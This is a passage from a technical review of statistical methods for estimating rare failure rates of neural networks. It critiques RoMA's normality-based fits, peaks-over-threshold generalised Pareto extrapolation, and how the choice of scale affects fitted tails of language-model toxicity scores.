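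The second example is closer to the intended use. The scores of another picture fail the normality test but pass after a transform with λ = 0.534. The transformed scores have a mean of −0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.092. The limit of 0.6 becomes −0.447, which is 3.73 standard deviations above the mean (3.71 in the paper, presumably from unrounded figures). The estimated failure rate is about 1 in 10,000, so only about one of the 10,000 copies would be expected to fail, which is too few to estimate the rate well by counting.

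### How much depends on λ

The second example also shows how strongly the estimate depends on λ. Reversing the transform puts the median score at 0.358 and the standard deviation near the median at 0.057, or 0.159 times the median. For any other λ, we can draw a power-normal curve with the same median and local spread. On that curve, a limit r times the median is (r^λ − 1)/(0.159λ) standard deviations from the median, or ln(r)/0.159 when λ is zero.

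The table gives the resulting failure rates for limits of 0.6 and 0.775. At 0.775, the fitted curve happens to give the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹.

| λ | Standard deviations to 0.6 | Failure rate at 0.6 | Failure rate at 0.775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.53 | 6 × 10⁻³ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0 | 3.24 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.534 (fitted) | 3.73 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 | 4.24 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻¹³ |

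The estimates for λ = 0 and λ = 1 differ by a factor of about 50 at 0.6 and more than four million at 0.775. The two curves are closer where data are plentiful. Above a score of 0.48, which is two standard deviations out on the fitted curve, they predict 324 and 159 of the 10,000 copies respectively, a factor of two.

With 10,000 copies, that factor of two is easy to detect. The standard error of λ is about 5.1/√n for scores with this spread, or 0.05 here, so we can rule out both λ = 0 and λ = 1 if the scores are power-normal. Moving λ by two standard errors changes the estimate at 0.6 by a factor of about 1.5 and the estimate at 0.775 by a factor of four or five, which is quite good for such a rare event.

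But RoMA's main experiments used 1,000 copies per picture, which raises the standard error to 0.16 and gives a 95% range for λ of about 0.2 to 0.86. Across that range, the estimated failure rate falls from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ at a limit of 0.6, and from 7 × 10⁻⁸ to 3 × 10⁻¹² at 0.775. RoMA returns a single number without an interval, so readers can't tell from its output how uncertain the estimate is.

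All of this assumes that one λ describes the whole distribution. Box-Cox has only one parameter and mainly corrects skewness, so it can do little about scores that have two peaks or tails that are too heavy on both sides. The standard error for λ also doesn't account for the possibility that no value of λ fits the tail.

### What the normality test can establish

Levy and Katz argue that the Anderson-Darling test guarantees sound scores because it prevents the algorithm from treating a non-normal distribution as normal. By their argument, RoMA may sometimes return no answer but should not return a wrong one.

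The test makes RoMA safer than methods that assume normality without checking. It detects badly skewed scores, for which giving no estimate is much better than giving one. But failing to reject normality doesn't prove it, and the difference between the two is very large for rare failures.

Suppose a network's scores are exactly normal except that one noisy copy in 10,000 triggers unusual behaviour and is misclassified with high confidence. A sample of 1,000 copies has a 90% chance of containing no such copy. It is then an ordinary sample from a normal distribution and passes a normality test as often as any other, so the fitted curve may give a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ when the true rate is at least 10⁻⁴. No other test on the same sample could detect the problem, because the sample contains no trace of it. The limit is the same as in the rule of three. Without further assumptions about the network,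 a normality test on 1,000 copies cannot exclude a failure rate of 3 in 1,000 with more confidence than counting failures can.

Even when a sample contains an extreme score, the Anderson-Darling test may not reject normality. If the scores were normal, only about one in 3,500 samples of 1,000 would contain a score five standard deviations above the mean, so finding one is strong evidence against a normal tail. Yet such a score raises the test statistic by only about 0.06 on average, and the threshold for rejection is about 0.57. The test gives the tails more weight than some other tests do, but it adds up discrepancies over the whole sample, so one point in a thousand contributes little. The bent function from the previous section would therefore often pass, since a sample of 1,000 usually contains at most a couple of points beyond the bend.

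Small departures from normality are harder to detect in small samples, so a tester who runs fewer copies gets fewer refusals. Levy and Katz suggest that a user can sometimes get round a refusal by increasing the sample size or evaluating other pictures. A larger sample is reasonable if the first refusal was one of the 15% of false alarms, but if the scores are truly non-normal it makes another refusal more likely. Evaluating another picture gives no estimate for the original one. A user who keeps drawing new samples until one passes loses much of the test's protection.

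### Checks against exact failure rates

*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) provides the best evidence for RoMA's accuracy. It compares RoMA with Exact Count, an algorithm that divides the input space into regions and computes the exact share of the space that leads to failure. Exact Count is only practical for very small networks. On the six networks it could finish within 24 hours, RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of the exact values.

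| True failure rate | RoMA's estimate |
|---|---|
| 10.60% | 9.64% |
| 20.88% | 20.76% |
| 50.33% | 50.48% |
| 55.44% | 54.44% |
| 68.20% | 67.94% |
| 95.35% | 95.41% |

None of these failures is rare. Counting the errors in 1,000 random trials would measure the first rate with a standard error of about one percentage point, so RoMA does no better here than the counting it is meant to replace. An error of one percentage point is also 10,000 times as large as a failure rate of one in a million. RoMA also estimated failure rates between about 0.8% and 2.8% for five networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, but Exact Count timed out on all of them, so there is nothing to compare these estimates with.

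Levy and colleagues then applied RoMA to two versions of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters. Both versions classified sentences as positive or negative. When the researchers replaced words with others of similar meaning, the scores were normal for 81.60% of the 1,821 test sentences on one version and 75.07% on the other.

Typing errors were harder to fit. The researchers made 500 versions of each of 500 sentences by changing single characters, and the scores failed the normality test even after a Box-Cox transform. They computed robustness scores anyway and got 94.44% and 93.94% for the two versions of the model. Because the number of possible single-character changes is limited, they could also test every one on all 1,821 sentences, which gave true figures of 94.61% and 93.84%.

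The agreement is close, but at failure rates of about 6%, a sample of 250,000 altered sentences contains roughly 14,000 failures, so a simple count should also come close. The comparison may not test the normal curve at all. In their experiment with similar words, Levy and colleagues define robustness as the percentage of altered inputs that keep a confidence above 0.50 in the correct class. If they calculated the typing figures the same way, they compared a partial count with a complete one.

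### From single pictures to certificates

A rate for one picture is of limited use to someone approving a system. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) extend the method to whole classes in *gRoMA* by running RoMA on 100 pictures per class and averaging the results. They tested it on DenseNet, another image classifier, counting a failure when noise changed the network's confidence in the class by 0.07 or more. The average estimated probability of no failure ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes, whose pictures all showed one type of Airbus.

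gRoMA adds an error margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a sample is likely to stray from the true average. The chance of an error above five percentage points came out at less than 0.16% for every class. But the estimated failure rates are between 0.09% and 0.48%, so the margin is at least ten times larger than the quantity it qualifies.

The error margin also accounts only for the choice of pictures. If RoMA underestimates every picture's failure rate by a factor of ten, the average will be ten times too low and the margin will not reflect it. Hoeffding's inequality also does not strictly guarantee this margin, because it needs limits that the averaged quantity can never cross. For a probability, those limits are 0 and 1, which give no useful guarantee for a five-point error with 100 pictures. gRoMA instead uses limits five standard deviations on either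 side of the mean, which it justifies by assuming normality a second time.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose using these tools to certify AI systems for regulators. An authority would first set an acceptable failure probability and define the range of disturbances the system must withstand. The developer would then use RoMA and gRoMA to compute an upper bound on the failure rate, and the system would pass if the bound was low enough. One advantage of separating the two steps is that somebody has to state publicly what risk is acceptable. The main example is a car's emergency braking system with a target of 10⁻⁹ per operational hour. Levy and Perl present it as a proof of concept and leave tests on a deployed system to future work.

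They say that Hoeffding's inequality lets the developer calculate in advance how many samples a target of 10⁻⁹ requires at 99% confidence. With limits of 0 and 1 and a margin as small as the target, it requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ pictures. Counting failures directly would take far fewer, because 4.6 billion trials without a failure establish the same bound. With limits of five standard deviations, a few hundred pictures could be enough if RoMA's estimates for different pictures vary by only about 10⁻⁹, but the certificate then depends on the fitted tails. RoMA also gives a failure rate per noisy picture, whereas the target is per hour. A camera that takes ten pictures a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so if each were an independent chance to fail, the permitted rate per picture would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

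Levy and Perl accept that RoMA cannot support a certificate when the scores fail the normality test, but they cite the typing experiment as evidence that its estimates can still be accurate in such cases. They suggest that the developer either test every possible input, which is feasible only for small problems, or narrow the range of disturbances until the scores become normal and declare the rest uncertified. Their example of narrowing is to replace typing errors with substitutions of similar words. The resulting certificate would apply only when users make no typing errors. Narrowing is more defensible when the developer can prevent the excluded disturbances or detect them during use, and Levy and Perl do propose a monitor that would switch the system to a safe fallback.

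They also warn that random sampling can miss a narrow region of inputs where the network fails badly, and that RoMA would then certify an unsafe system. In saying so, they concede the main objection to the soundness claim, because the normality test uses the same sample and misses the same region.

Another tool from the same research group, DEM (Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024), checks individual decisions while the network is in use, without fitting a curve. It makes noisy copies of the input, counts how many the network assigns to the same class as the original, and refers the decision to a human if the count is too low. Katz and colleagues considered modelling the distribution of adversarial inputs (inputs altered slightly so that the network gets them wrong) but concluded that current statistical tools could not determine it. In their tests, the method caught between 86% and 99% of such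 inputs, depending on the class and the network. They say this performance does not yet meet aviation standards overall.

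## Fitting the worst margins with a generalised Pareto distribution

The Gaussian and power-transformed fits estimate the shape of the tail from the whole sample, most of which lies far from failure. The peaks over threshold (POT) method instead uses only the exceedances, the observations above a high threshold. The tester fits a generalised Pareto distribution (GPD) to the amounts by which these exceed the threshold, then extends the fitted distribution to the failure level. A theorem from the 1970s supports the use of this two-parameter family.

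### The limit for amounts over a high threshold

In *Weak Limits of Residual Life Times*, Laurens de Haan (1971) posed the problem as finding the distribution of a light bulb's remaining life after it has burned for t hours. If lifetimes are exponential, this distribution is the same for every t. For other lifetimes it changes with t, but after rescaling it may converge to a limit as t grows. For a classifier, the shortfall replaces the lifetime, the threshold replaces t, and the amount by which the shortfall exceeds the threshold replaces the remaining life.

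Very few limits are possible. Let S(x) be the limiting probability that the rescaled amount over the threshold is more than x. If we raise the threshold by y, the amounts over the new threshold must follow the same limit with a new scale, A(y). The probability of passing both levels is the product of the two separate probabilities, so

S(y + xA(y)) = S(x)S(y).

Swapping x and y doesn't change the right-hand side, so y + xA(y) must equal x + yA(x). This is possible only if A is a straight line, A(x) = 1 + ξx for some constant ξ. De Haan worked this out for distributions without an upper limit, where ξ is zero or positive, but the resulting formula also works for negative ξ. It gives the GPD, under which an exceedance is more than y above the threshold with probability

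(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ) if ξ ≠ 0, and e^(−y/σ) if ξ = 0.

The scale σ sets the units and the shape ξ determines the kind of tail.

Balkema and de Haan (1974), in *Residual Life Time at Great Age*, and Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, proved the general theorem that now carries their three names. Let x_F be the endpoint of the shortfall Y, which may be infinite, and let F_u(y) be the probability that Y − u is at most y, given that Y exceeds u. Let G be the corresponding probability under the GPD. Then for some ξ and some scale σ(u) that depends on the threshold,

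sup |F_u(y) − G(y; ξ, σ(u))| → 0 as u → x_F,

where the supremum is over all y between 0 and x_F − u. In words, as the threshold rises, the largest gap between the true distribution of the amounts over it and a suitable GPD shrinks to zero.

The theorem holds exactly when the largest of n draws, shifted and rescaled by constants that may depend on n, converges as n grows to a distribution that is not concentrated at a single value. According to Pickands, all common continuous distributions meet this condition. Smith and Weissman, in *Extreme Values*, give some exceptions. One has tail probability 1/ln x, which falls more slowly than any negative power of x. Others are the Poisson and geometric distributions, whose whole-number values are too widely spaced for a smooth limit. Bai and colleagues note that nobody can verify the condition in practice, and that statisticians rely on its generality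 instead.

The theorem doesn't specify how fast the gap shrinks, so we can't use it to decide how high the threshold must be. It also concerns the absolute gap, whereas estimating a failure rate requires a small relative error. Suppose that one exceedance in a thousand is a failure. A gap of 0.001 would then allow an estimate of zero or twice the true rate, even though the fit would look excellent.

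Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026) faced this problem in *Extreme Binary Classification*, where they used POT to choose a classifier's cut-off. They wanted to miss fewer than one in n positive cases after seeing only n of them. To prove a guarantee, they had to assume that the gap shrinks faster than the share of observations above the threshold. They point out that this assumption fails for lognormal scores, and they describe their analysis as an "optimistic scenario". The assumption also fails for normal scores. If the threshold u is measured in standard deviations, the gap for normal scores shrinks roughly as a power of u, while the share above u shrinks like e^(−u²/2).

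### Three kinds of tail

When ξ is positive, the tail is a power law, and the probability of exceeding y eventually falls like y^(−1/ξ). If ξ = 0.5, for example, making a large y ten times larger divides this probability by about 100. A single observation can then make up a large share of a total. Smith and Weissman describe 393 insurance claims by an oil company, the largest of which accounted for 26% of the money.

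When ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and equal steps outwards divide the probability by the same factor. Normal and lognormal distributions both have ξ = 0 in the limit, although neither has an exactly exponential tail at any finite level.

When ξ is negative, the distribution has an endpoint at u + σ/|ξ|. If the failure level is beyond the endpoint, the estimated failure rate is exactly zero.

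The limiting shape can be irrelevant in practice. For the linear margin under uniform noise, the limiting ξ is −1/d, or −0.0003 for a picture with 3,072 pixel values, but as we saw, the tail takes that form only at probabilities below about 10⁻⁹³⁸¹. At any threshold a tester could use, the fitted ξ reflects the nearly normal part of the distribution.

### From exceedances to a failure rate

The procedure has four steps.

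1. Run the classifier on n random inputs and compute the shortfalls.
2. Choose a threshold u below the failure level and count the k exceedances.
3. Fit ξ and σ to the k amounts over the threshold, y₁ to y_k.
4. Multiply the share of exceedances, k/n, by the fitted probability that an exceedance reaches the failure level.

Since a shortfall fails at zero, the distance from the threshold to failure is −u, and the estimate is

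(k/n)(1 − ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The usual method for step 3 is maximum likelihood, which chooses the ξ and σ that minimise

k ln σ + (1 + 1/ξ) Σ ln(1 + ξyᵢ/σ).

No formula gives the maximum likelihood estimates of ξ and σ directly, so a computer has to search for them. Smith and Weissman describe a way to search over only the ratio τ = ξ/σ, because for any given τ the best ξ is the average of ln(1 + τyᵢ). The search must exclude values of ξ below −1, where the likelihood grows without limit as the endpoint approaches the largest observation.

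In the running example of 10,000 shortfalls, 100 exceeded −2.97. If we take that as the threshold, the distance to failure is 2.97. Because the shortfalls match a normal distribution, a typical fit has ξ = −0.09 and σ = 0.37. The fitted probability that an exceedance reaches zero is then (1 − 0.09 × 2.97/0.37)^(1/0.09), or about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷. Multiplying by 0.01, the fraction of shortfalls above the threshold, gives a failure rate of 6.5 × 10⁻⁹. The Gaussian fit to the same data gave 5.8 × 10⁻⁸, about nine times as high.

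### How uncertain the estimate is

With k exceedances, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k if the true ξ is above −1/2. Below that value, the endpoint affects the likelihood so strongly that the usual theory fails. Dekkers and de Haan (1989) credit the large-sample theory of this procedure to a 1987 paper by Richard Smith. Smith and Weissman give the full covariance matrix of the two parameters.

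In the running example, the estimated failure rate is sensitive to ξ, which has a standard error of 0.09. If we raise ξ by one standard error and keep the average exceedance the same, the tail becomes exponential and the estimate rises to 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. The estimate falls to zero if we lower ξ by the same amount, because the tail then ends before it reaches failure.

For an exponential tail, the covariance matrix leads to a simple formula. Let L be the natural logarithm of the exceedance rate divided by the failure rate, which measures how far the fit has to extrapolate. The standard error of the logarithm of the estimated failure rate is then about

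(L/√k) × √(1 + (L/2 − 1)²).

For large L, the standard error grows like L²/(2√k), so doubling L roughly quadruples it. The table converts it into a factor by which the estimate is typically too high or too low.

| Trials | Exceedances | True failure rate | One standard error, as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1.8 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1 in ten billion | 38 |
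| 10,000 | 100 | 1 in a million | 31 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 in a million | 6 |

These figures are calculated as if the tail above the threshold were exactly a GPD, so they leave out any error that arises when the true tail has a different shape.

### Choosing the threshold

Lowering the threshold, as the last two rows of the table suggest, gives more exceedances and so reduces the variance of the estimate. It also brings in observations from further inside the distribution, where the GPD may fit badly, and this can bias the estimate. The tester has to balance the two effects when choosing a threshold.

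The bias can be severe for normal data. Suppose the failure level is 4.75 standard deviations above the mean, so that the true rate is one in a million. A typical fit to the top 1% of the data gives about half the true rate. Fitting the top 10% uses more exceedances, so the estimate varies less between samples, but it is much less accurate. A typical fit then has an endpoint at about 5 standard deviations, barely past the failure level, and its estimate is several hundred times too low.

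Two kinds of plot can help. A mean-excess plot shows, for each threshold v, the average amount by which the exceedances pass it. If the amounts over u follow a GPD with ξ below 1, the mean excess over any higher threshold v is

(σ + ξ(v − u))/(1 − ξ).

This is a straight line in v, which slopes upwards for a power law, is flat for an exponential tail and slopes downwards for a tail with an endpoint. The tester looks for the lowest threshold above which the plot is roughly straight, but the plot gets noisier towards the right, where it matters most. *Estimation of Mean Residual Life* (2017) shows that the variance of the estimated mean excess at a given level is inversely proportional to the probability of exceeding that level. For an exponential tail with k observations above the level, the relative error is 1/√k, which is about 32% for ten observations.

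A stability plot shows the fitted parameters at many thresholds. Once the threshold u is high enough for the GPD to fit, raising it further should leave ξ unchanged and change σ by ξ times the increase. The tester therefore plots ξ and σ − ξu against u and looks for the threshold where both level off. But fits at neighbouring thresholds share most of their exceedances, so a run of similar values is weaker evidence of a good fit than it appears.

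Bai and colleagues say that the mean-excess plot works better in some cases than in others, and they use fixed quantiles as thresholds. Fixing the quantile prevents a tester from adjusting the threshold until she likes the answer.

### A normal tail from its 99.9% quantile

The normal distribution is a good test because we know its tail exactly and its convergence to the GPD is known to be slow. Its 99.9% quantile is 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, and observations above that quantile exceed it by 0.277 standard deviations on average. The simplest extrapolation uses the limiting shape, ξ = 0, which gives an exponential tail with this mean excess.

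At a failure level of 4.74 standard deviations, which is 1.65 above the threshold, the exponential tail gives 0.001 × e^(−1.65/0.277), or about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶. The true probability is 1.05 × 10⁻⁶, so the estimate is about two and a half times too high. At 6.32 standard deviations, the same calculation gives about 8.4 × 10⁻⁹, which is 66 times too high, since the true probability is 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The calculation uses the exact quantile and mean excess, so these errors don't come from sampling. An exponential tail has the same mean excess at every threshold. The mean excess of a normal tail keeps falling as the threshold rises, from 0.34 at the 99% quantile to 0.28 at 99.9% and 0.24 at 99.99%, so the exponential curve drops too slowly.

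A GPD can match a falling mean excess only if ξ is negative. Smith and Weissman show that the best approximation to the largest of many normal observations has ξ of about −1/b², where b is roughly the level, in standard deviations, that one observation in the sample exceeds. The same formula approximates the shape above a threshold at b. This ξ tends to zero as b grows, but very slowly. A ξ of −0.01 would need a threshold of about 10 standard deviations, which a normal observation exceeds with probability 8 × 10⁻²⁴. At 3.09 standard deviations the formula gives −0.10, and a typical maximum likelihood fit to the exceedances gives about −0.064.

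The negative ξ improves the fit near the threshold but gives the fitted distribution an endpoint, which the normal distribution doesn't have. Under a GPD with negative ξ, the mean excess falls linearly to zero at the endpoint. The normal distribution's mean excess falls more and more slowly, roughly as one over the threshold, and never reaches zero. A typical fit above 3.09 has its endpoint at about 7.7 standard deviations. At the nearer failure level it gives 9.6 × 10⁻⁷, which is within 10% of the truth. At the farther one it gives about 6 × 10⁻¹², some 20 times too low, because the fitted curve is already falling towards zero as it nears the endpoint.

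That result is for a typical sample. With 1,000 exceedances, the standard error of ξ is 0.03. If ξ is estimated at −0.094 (one standard error below the typical value) or lower, the endpoint is below 6.32 standard deviations and the estimated failure rate is zero. This should happen in about 15% of samples.

Smith and Weissman conclude from the normal case that, in general, a fitted distribution with an endpoint doesn't show that the real one has an endpoint. Even when an endpoint is plausible, its position can be very uncertain. They refitted 92 years of annual maximum floods at Hartford, Connecticut, using the distribution for maxima that corresponds to the GPD. The estimated endpoint was 33.2 feet. A 95% interval computed from its standard error ran from 28.1 to 38.3 feet, which includes endpoints lower than a recorded flood of 30 feet. A Bayesian analysis, which does not force the interval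 to be symmetric, gave 30.8 to 48.6 feet.

POT is clearly more accurate than the Gaussian fit when the score bends before the threshold. For the earlier bent function, whose score rises five times as fast beyond 3 standard deviations, the Gaussian estimate was about thirty billion times too low. The POT threshold, the 99.9% quantile, lies just beyond the bend. Above the threshold, the score is a stretched normal tail, and stretching changes σ but not ξ or the estimated failure rate. A typical POT fit gives a failure rate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is correct to two figures. POT would be less reliable if the bend lay beyond the threshold, especially if few of the exceedances reached it.

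### Bai, Lam and Engelke's experiments

Bai and colleagues tested POT on problems whose true failure rates they knew or could measure closely. In the first problem, each trial averages ten independent standard normal numbers and fails if the average reaches a threshold. They used the two thresholds from the worked case, 1.5 and 2, which are 4.74 and 6.32 standard deviations above the mean. They ran a million trials, fitted a GPD to the averages above each of the 99%, 99.9% and 99.99% sample quantiles, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times.

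| True rate and method | Mean estimate | Standard deviation | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.05 × 10⁻⁶** | | | |
| Naive sampling | 1.13 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.05 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁶ |
| POT, top 1% | 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| POT, top 0.1% | 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| POT, top 0.01% | 1.00 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| **1.27 × 10⁻¹⁰** | | | |
| Naive sampling | 0 | 0 | 0 |
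| POT, top 1% | 5.7 × 10⁻¹³ | 3.7 × 10⁻¹² | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| POT, top 0.1% | 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹² |
| POT, top 0.01% | 5.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹² |

At a failure rate of one in a million, POT helped. With the middle threshold, the estimates were nearly right on average and their standard deviation was 58% of the true rate, very close to what the formula for exponential tails predicts. Naive sampling would need almost three times as many trials to reach the same standard deviation. The lowest threshold gave steadier estimates, with a slightly smaller root-mean-square error. Bai and colleagues still prefer the middle threshold, which is sensible for failure rates because more than three quarters of the estimates from the lowest threshold understated the risk.

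When the true failure rate was about one in ten billion, POT failed. With the middle threshold, the mean estimate was more than four times too high and the median more than 70 times too low. The mean was high only because of a few very large estimates, the largest about 300 times the true rate. The middle half of the estimates ran from 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, a range of nearly eight orders of magnitude. With each of the other two thresholds, at least a quarter of the estimates were exactly zero. Someone who ran the experiment once would have no good way to tell whether her estimate was near the low or high end of the range.

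Bai and colleagues conclude that POT may be unsuitable when the failure level is too far from the threshold, but their heavy-tailed cases show that distance in units of the score is a poor guide. In these cases they replaced the normal numbers with Pareto ones, which exceed x with probability x^(−α), and chose failure levels with true rates of about 10⁻⁷. With α = 1.5, the failure level is roughly 400 times the 99.9% quantile, compared with only twice the quantile in the normal case where POT failed. POT still worked because a power law is a GPD with positive ξ and the tail kept the same shape out to the failure level. It also had to extrapolate across only four factors of ten in probability beyond the threshold, compared with nearly seven in the normal case.

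The table gives the results in units of 10⁻⁷.

| α | Limiting ξ | True rate | Mean, POT top 1% | Mean, POT top 0.1% | Standard deviation, POT top 0.1% | Standard deviation, naive sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.09 | 0.63 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.12 | 0.72 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.02 | 0.75 | 1.20 | 0.85 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.01 | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 3.0 |

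With α = 1.5, naive sampling would need 25 times as many trials to match the standard deviation of POT with the middle threshold. The lowest threshold has an even smaller standard deviation there, 0.23, but at α = 5 its mean is four to five times too low. The average of ten such numbers looks almost normal over most of its range and becomes a power law only far out, so the top 1% still contains too much of the normal-looking part. The best threshold therefore depends on the tail, which the tester is trying to estimate. With α = 1.5, one of the 1,000 estimates from the highest threshold was about 500 times too high.

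Haxholli and Lorenzi (2023), in *On Tail Decay Rate Estimation of Loss Function Distributions*, describe a more extreme version of the same problem. Half of the observations come from a normal distribution with a large mean and the other half from a very heavy-tailed one centred much lower. Far enough out, the heavy tail determines the probabilities. But in a sample of ordinary size, the largest observations may all come from the normal half, so POT extrapolates the wrong tail. They propose estimating ξ separately for each component and taking the largest value, which requires knowing which component each observation came from. A tester could do this for clean and damaged road signs if she had labelled them, but not for a cause of failure she hadn't thought of.

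Bai and colleagues also applied POT to a simple neural network that they had trained to read handwritten digits with over 97% accuracy. They added independent random noise to each of the 784 pixels of a picture that the network classified correctly, and used the shortfall computed from the logits as the score. They measured the true failure rates by pooling a billion trials, and all were close to one in a million. The table gives the results for the middle threshold in units of 10⁻⁶.

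| Noise in each pixel | True rate | Mean estimate | Standard deviation | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.10 | 1.03 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 1.07 | 1.22 | 0.45 | 1.16 |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 1.03 | 1.33 | 0.52 | 1.27 |

The standard deviations are between about 40% and 60% of those for naive sampling. POT also did better than naive sampling in simulations of a random walk and of customers passing through a series of queues, at rates between about 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. The results for the network with normal noise closely resemble those for the average of ten normal numbers, as we would expect if the margin is roughly linear in the noise. The hazard is also similar, since the lowest of the 1,000 estimates was 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹, which is 28,000 times too low.

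In all the network tests, a million trials contained about one failure on average, so the count that POT improved on was already roughly the right size. Bai and colleagues did not test a network with only 10,000 trials. With that few, a fit to the top 1% of the data would have a standard error of a factor of about 30, even if the tail were perfectly exponential.

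## The tails of network scores and the choice of scale

Bai and colleagues computed their shortfalls from logits. If they had used softmax confidences, the failures would have been the same, but the fitted tails and the resulting estimates of the failure rates could have been quite different.

### One tail on two scales

A softmax confidence cannot exceed 1, but the softmax formula puts no limit on the logits. With two classes, the confidence in the wrong class is s = 1/(1 + e^(−y)), where the logit shortfall y is the wrong class's logit minus the correct class's. The network fails when s reaches 0.5.

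Suppose the amounts by which y exceeds a threshold are exponential with mean b, so that ξ = 0 on the logit scale. When s is small, it is close to e^y, and the exponential of an exponential variable follows a power law. A GPD fitted to the confidences in this range has ξ close to +b. Near the cap of 1, 1 − s is close to e^(−y), so the probability that s comes within δ of 1 is proportional to δ^(1/b), as in a GPD with ξ = −b. The same data can therefore appear to have an exponential tail, a power-law tail or a tail with an endpoint, depending on the scale and the threshold.

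The choice of scale affects the estimated failure rate. Suppose 1% of the shortfalls exceed −4 and the mean excess b is 0.5. The true failure rate is 0.01 × e^(−8), or 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. On the confidence scale the threshold is 0.018, and a typical GPD fit has ξ = 0.45 and gives a failure rate of about 8 × 10⁻⁶, more than twice the true rate. If only errors made with more than 99% confidence count as failures, the true rate is 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the fit gives 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, about 5,000 times too high. The fit gives almost the same probability to confidences above 1, which are impossible.

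The logit scale works in this example only because we assumed an exponential tail on that scale, and no theorem makes logits the right scale in general. Any continuous distribution becomes exactly exponential if we replace each score with minus the logarithm of its tail probability, but this requires knowing the tail probabilities, which include the failure rate we want to estimate. Choosing a scale is therefore an assumption about the tail, much like choosing λ in the Box-Cox transform, and we can check that assumption only over the range of the data.

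### Toxicity scores from four language models

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, found that scale had a large effect in real data. Four open-weight language models each wrote one continuation for each of 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings. The classifier Detoxify then gave each continuation a toxicity probability between 0 and 1.

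These scores measure how bad an output is, not how close a classifier came to choosing the wrong class, so they are not margins. Zhou also wanted to find out whether ξ can distinguish models with similar average toxicity and similar averages over their worst tenth of outputs, not to estimate a failure rate. But POT depends on ξ whatever the score measures, and Detoxify's probabilities are capped in the same way as softmax confidences.

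The table gives the fitted shapes, with p-values from an Anderson-Darling test of whether the exceedances follow a GPD. Zhou rejects the GPD when p is below 0.05.

| Model | ξ, probabilities, top 5% | p | ξ, logits, top 1% | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | 0.080 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 | 0.020 | −0.06 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | 0.004 | −0.10 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.21 | 0.002 | −0.18 | 0.25 |

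On the probability scale, all four tails looked extremely heavy, and the test rejected the GPD for three of the models. A GPD with ξ above 1 has an infinite mean, which is impossible for a score that cannot exceed 1. When Zhou raised the threshold for Mistral-Nemo from 95% to 99%, its ξ changed from 1.21 to −1.01. Zhou then converted each probability s to a logit, ln(s/(1 − s)), and refitted. At the 99% threshold, ξ was between −0.18 and 0.00, and the test accepted the GPD for every model. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues had also found light tails in reward models, networks that score a language model's answers during training and have no cap on their raw outputs.

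Zhou attributes the misleading fits on the probability scale to the cap, and argues that when scores pile up at an upper limit, maximum likelihood gives ξ close to −1. At ξ = −1 the GPD is a uniform distribution. The Mistral-Nemo scores are consistent with this explanation at the 99% threshold, where 14% of the exceedances were above 0.9 and 9% were above 0.95, compared with the 7% that a uniform distribution would have put above 0.95.

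The ξ values near +1 at the 95% threshold more likely arose because that threshold was far below the cap; the pile-up does not explain them. In a smaller pilot with Qwen, the worst tenth of outputs had an average toxicity of only about 0.02. At such low values, the probability is close to the exponential of the logit, so a roughly exponential logit tail with a mean excess of about 1 would produce a ξ of about 1.

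The two halves of the table differ in threshold as well as scale. The top 5% of 30,000 outputs contains 1,500 exceedances and the top 1% only 300, and a bad fit is harder to detect in the smaller sample. On the logit scale, the GPD passed for all four models at only one of five thresholds, 99%, so changing the scale wasn't enough by itself for all four to pass. The fairest comparison is Mistral-Nemo at 99% on both scales, where the test rejected the GPD for probabilities (p = 0.002) but not for logits (p = 0.25).

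### How far the fitted shape can be trusted

Before the main runs, Zhou wrote down the conditions for claiming that two models have different tail shapes.

- Their average scores, and their averages over the worst tenth, must agree within set tolerances.
- Each model must have at least 500 exceedances and pass the Anderson-Darling test.
- Moving the threshold by two percentage points in either direction must change each ξ by less than 0.05.
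- The 95% intervals for the two values of ξ must not overlap, and the estimates must differ by more than 0.1.

The standard error of ξ determines how many exceedances such a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ between two shapes near ξ, with the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

k = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(1 + ξ)²/Δ²

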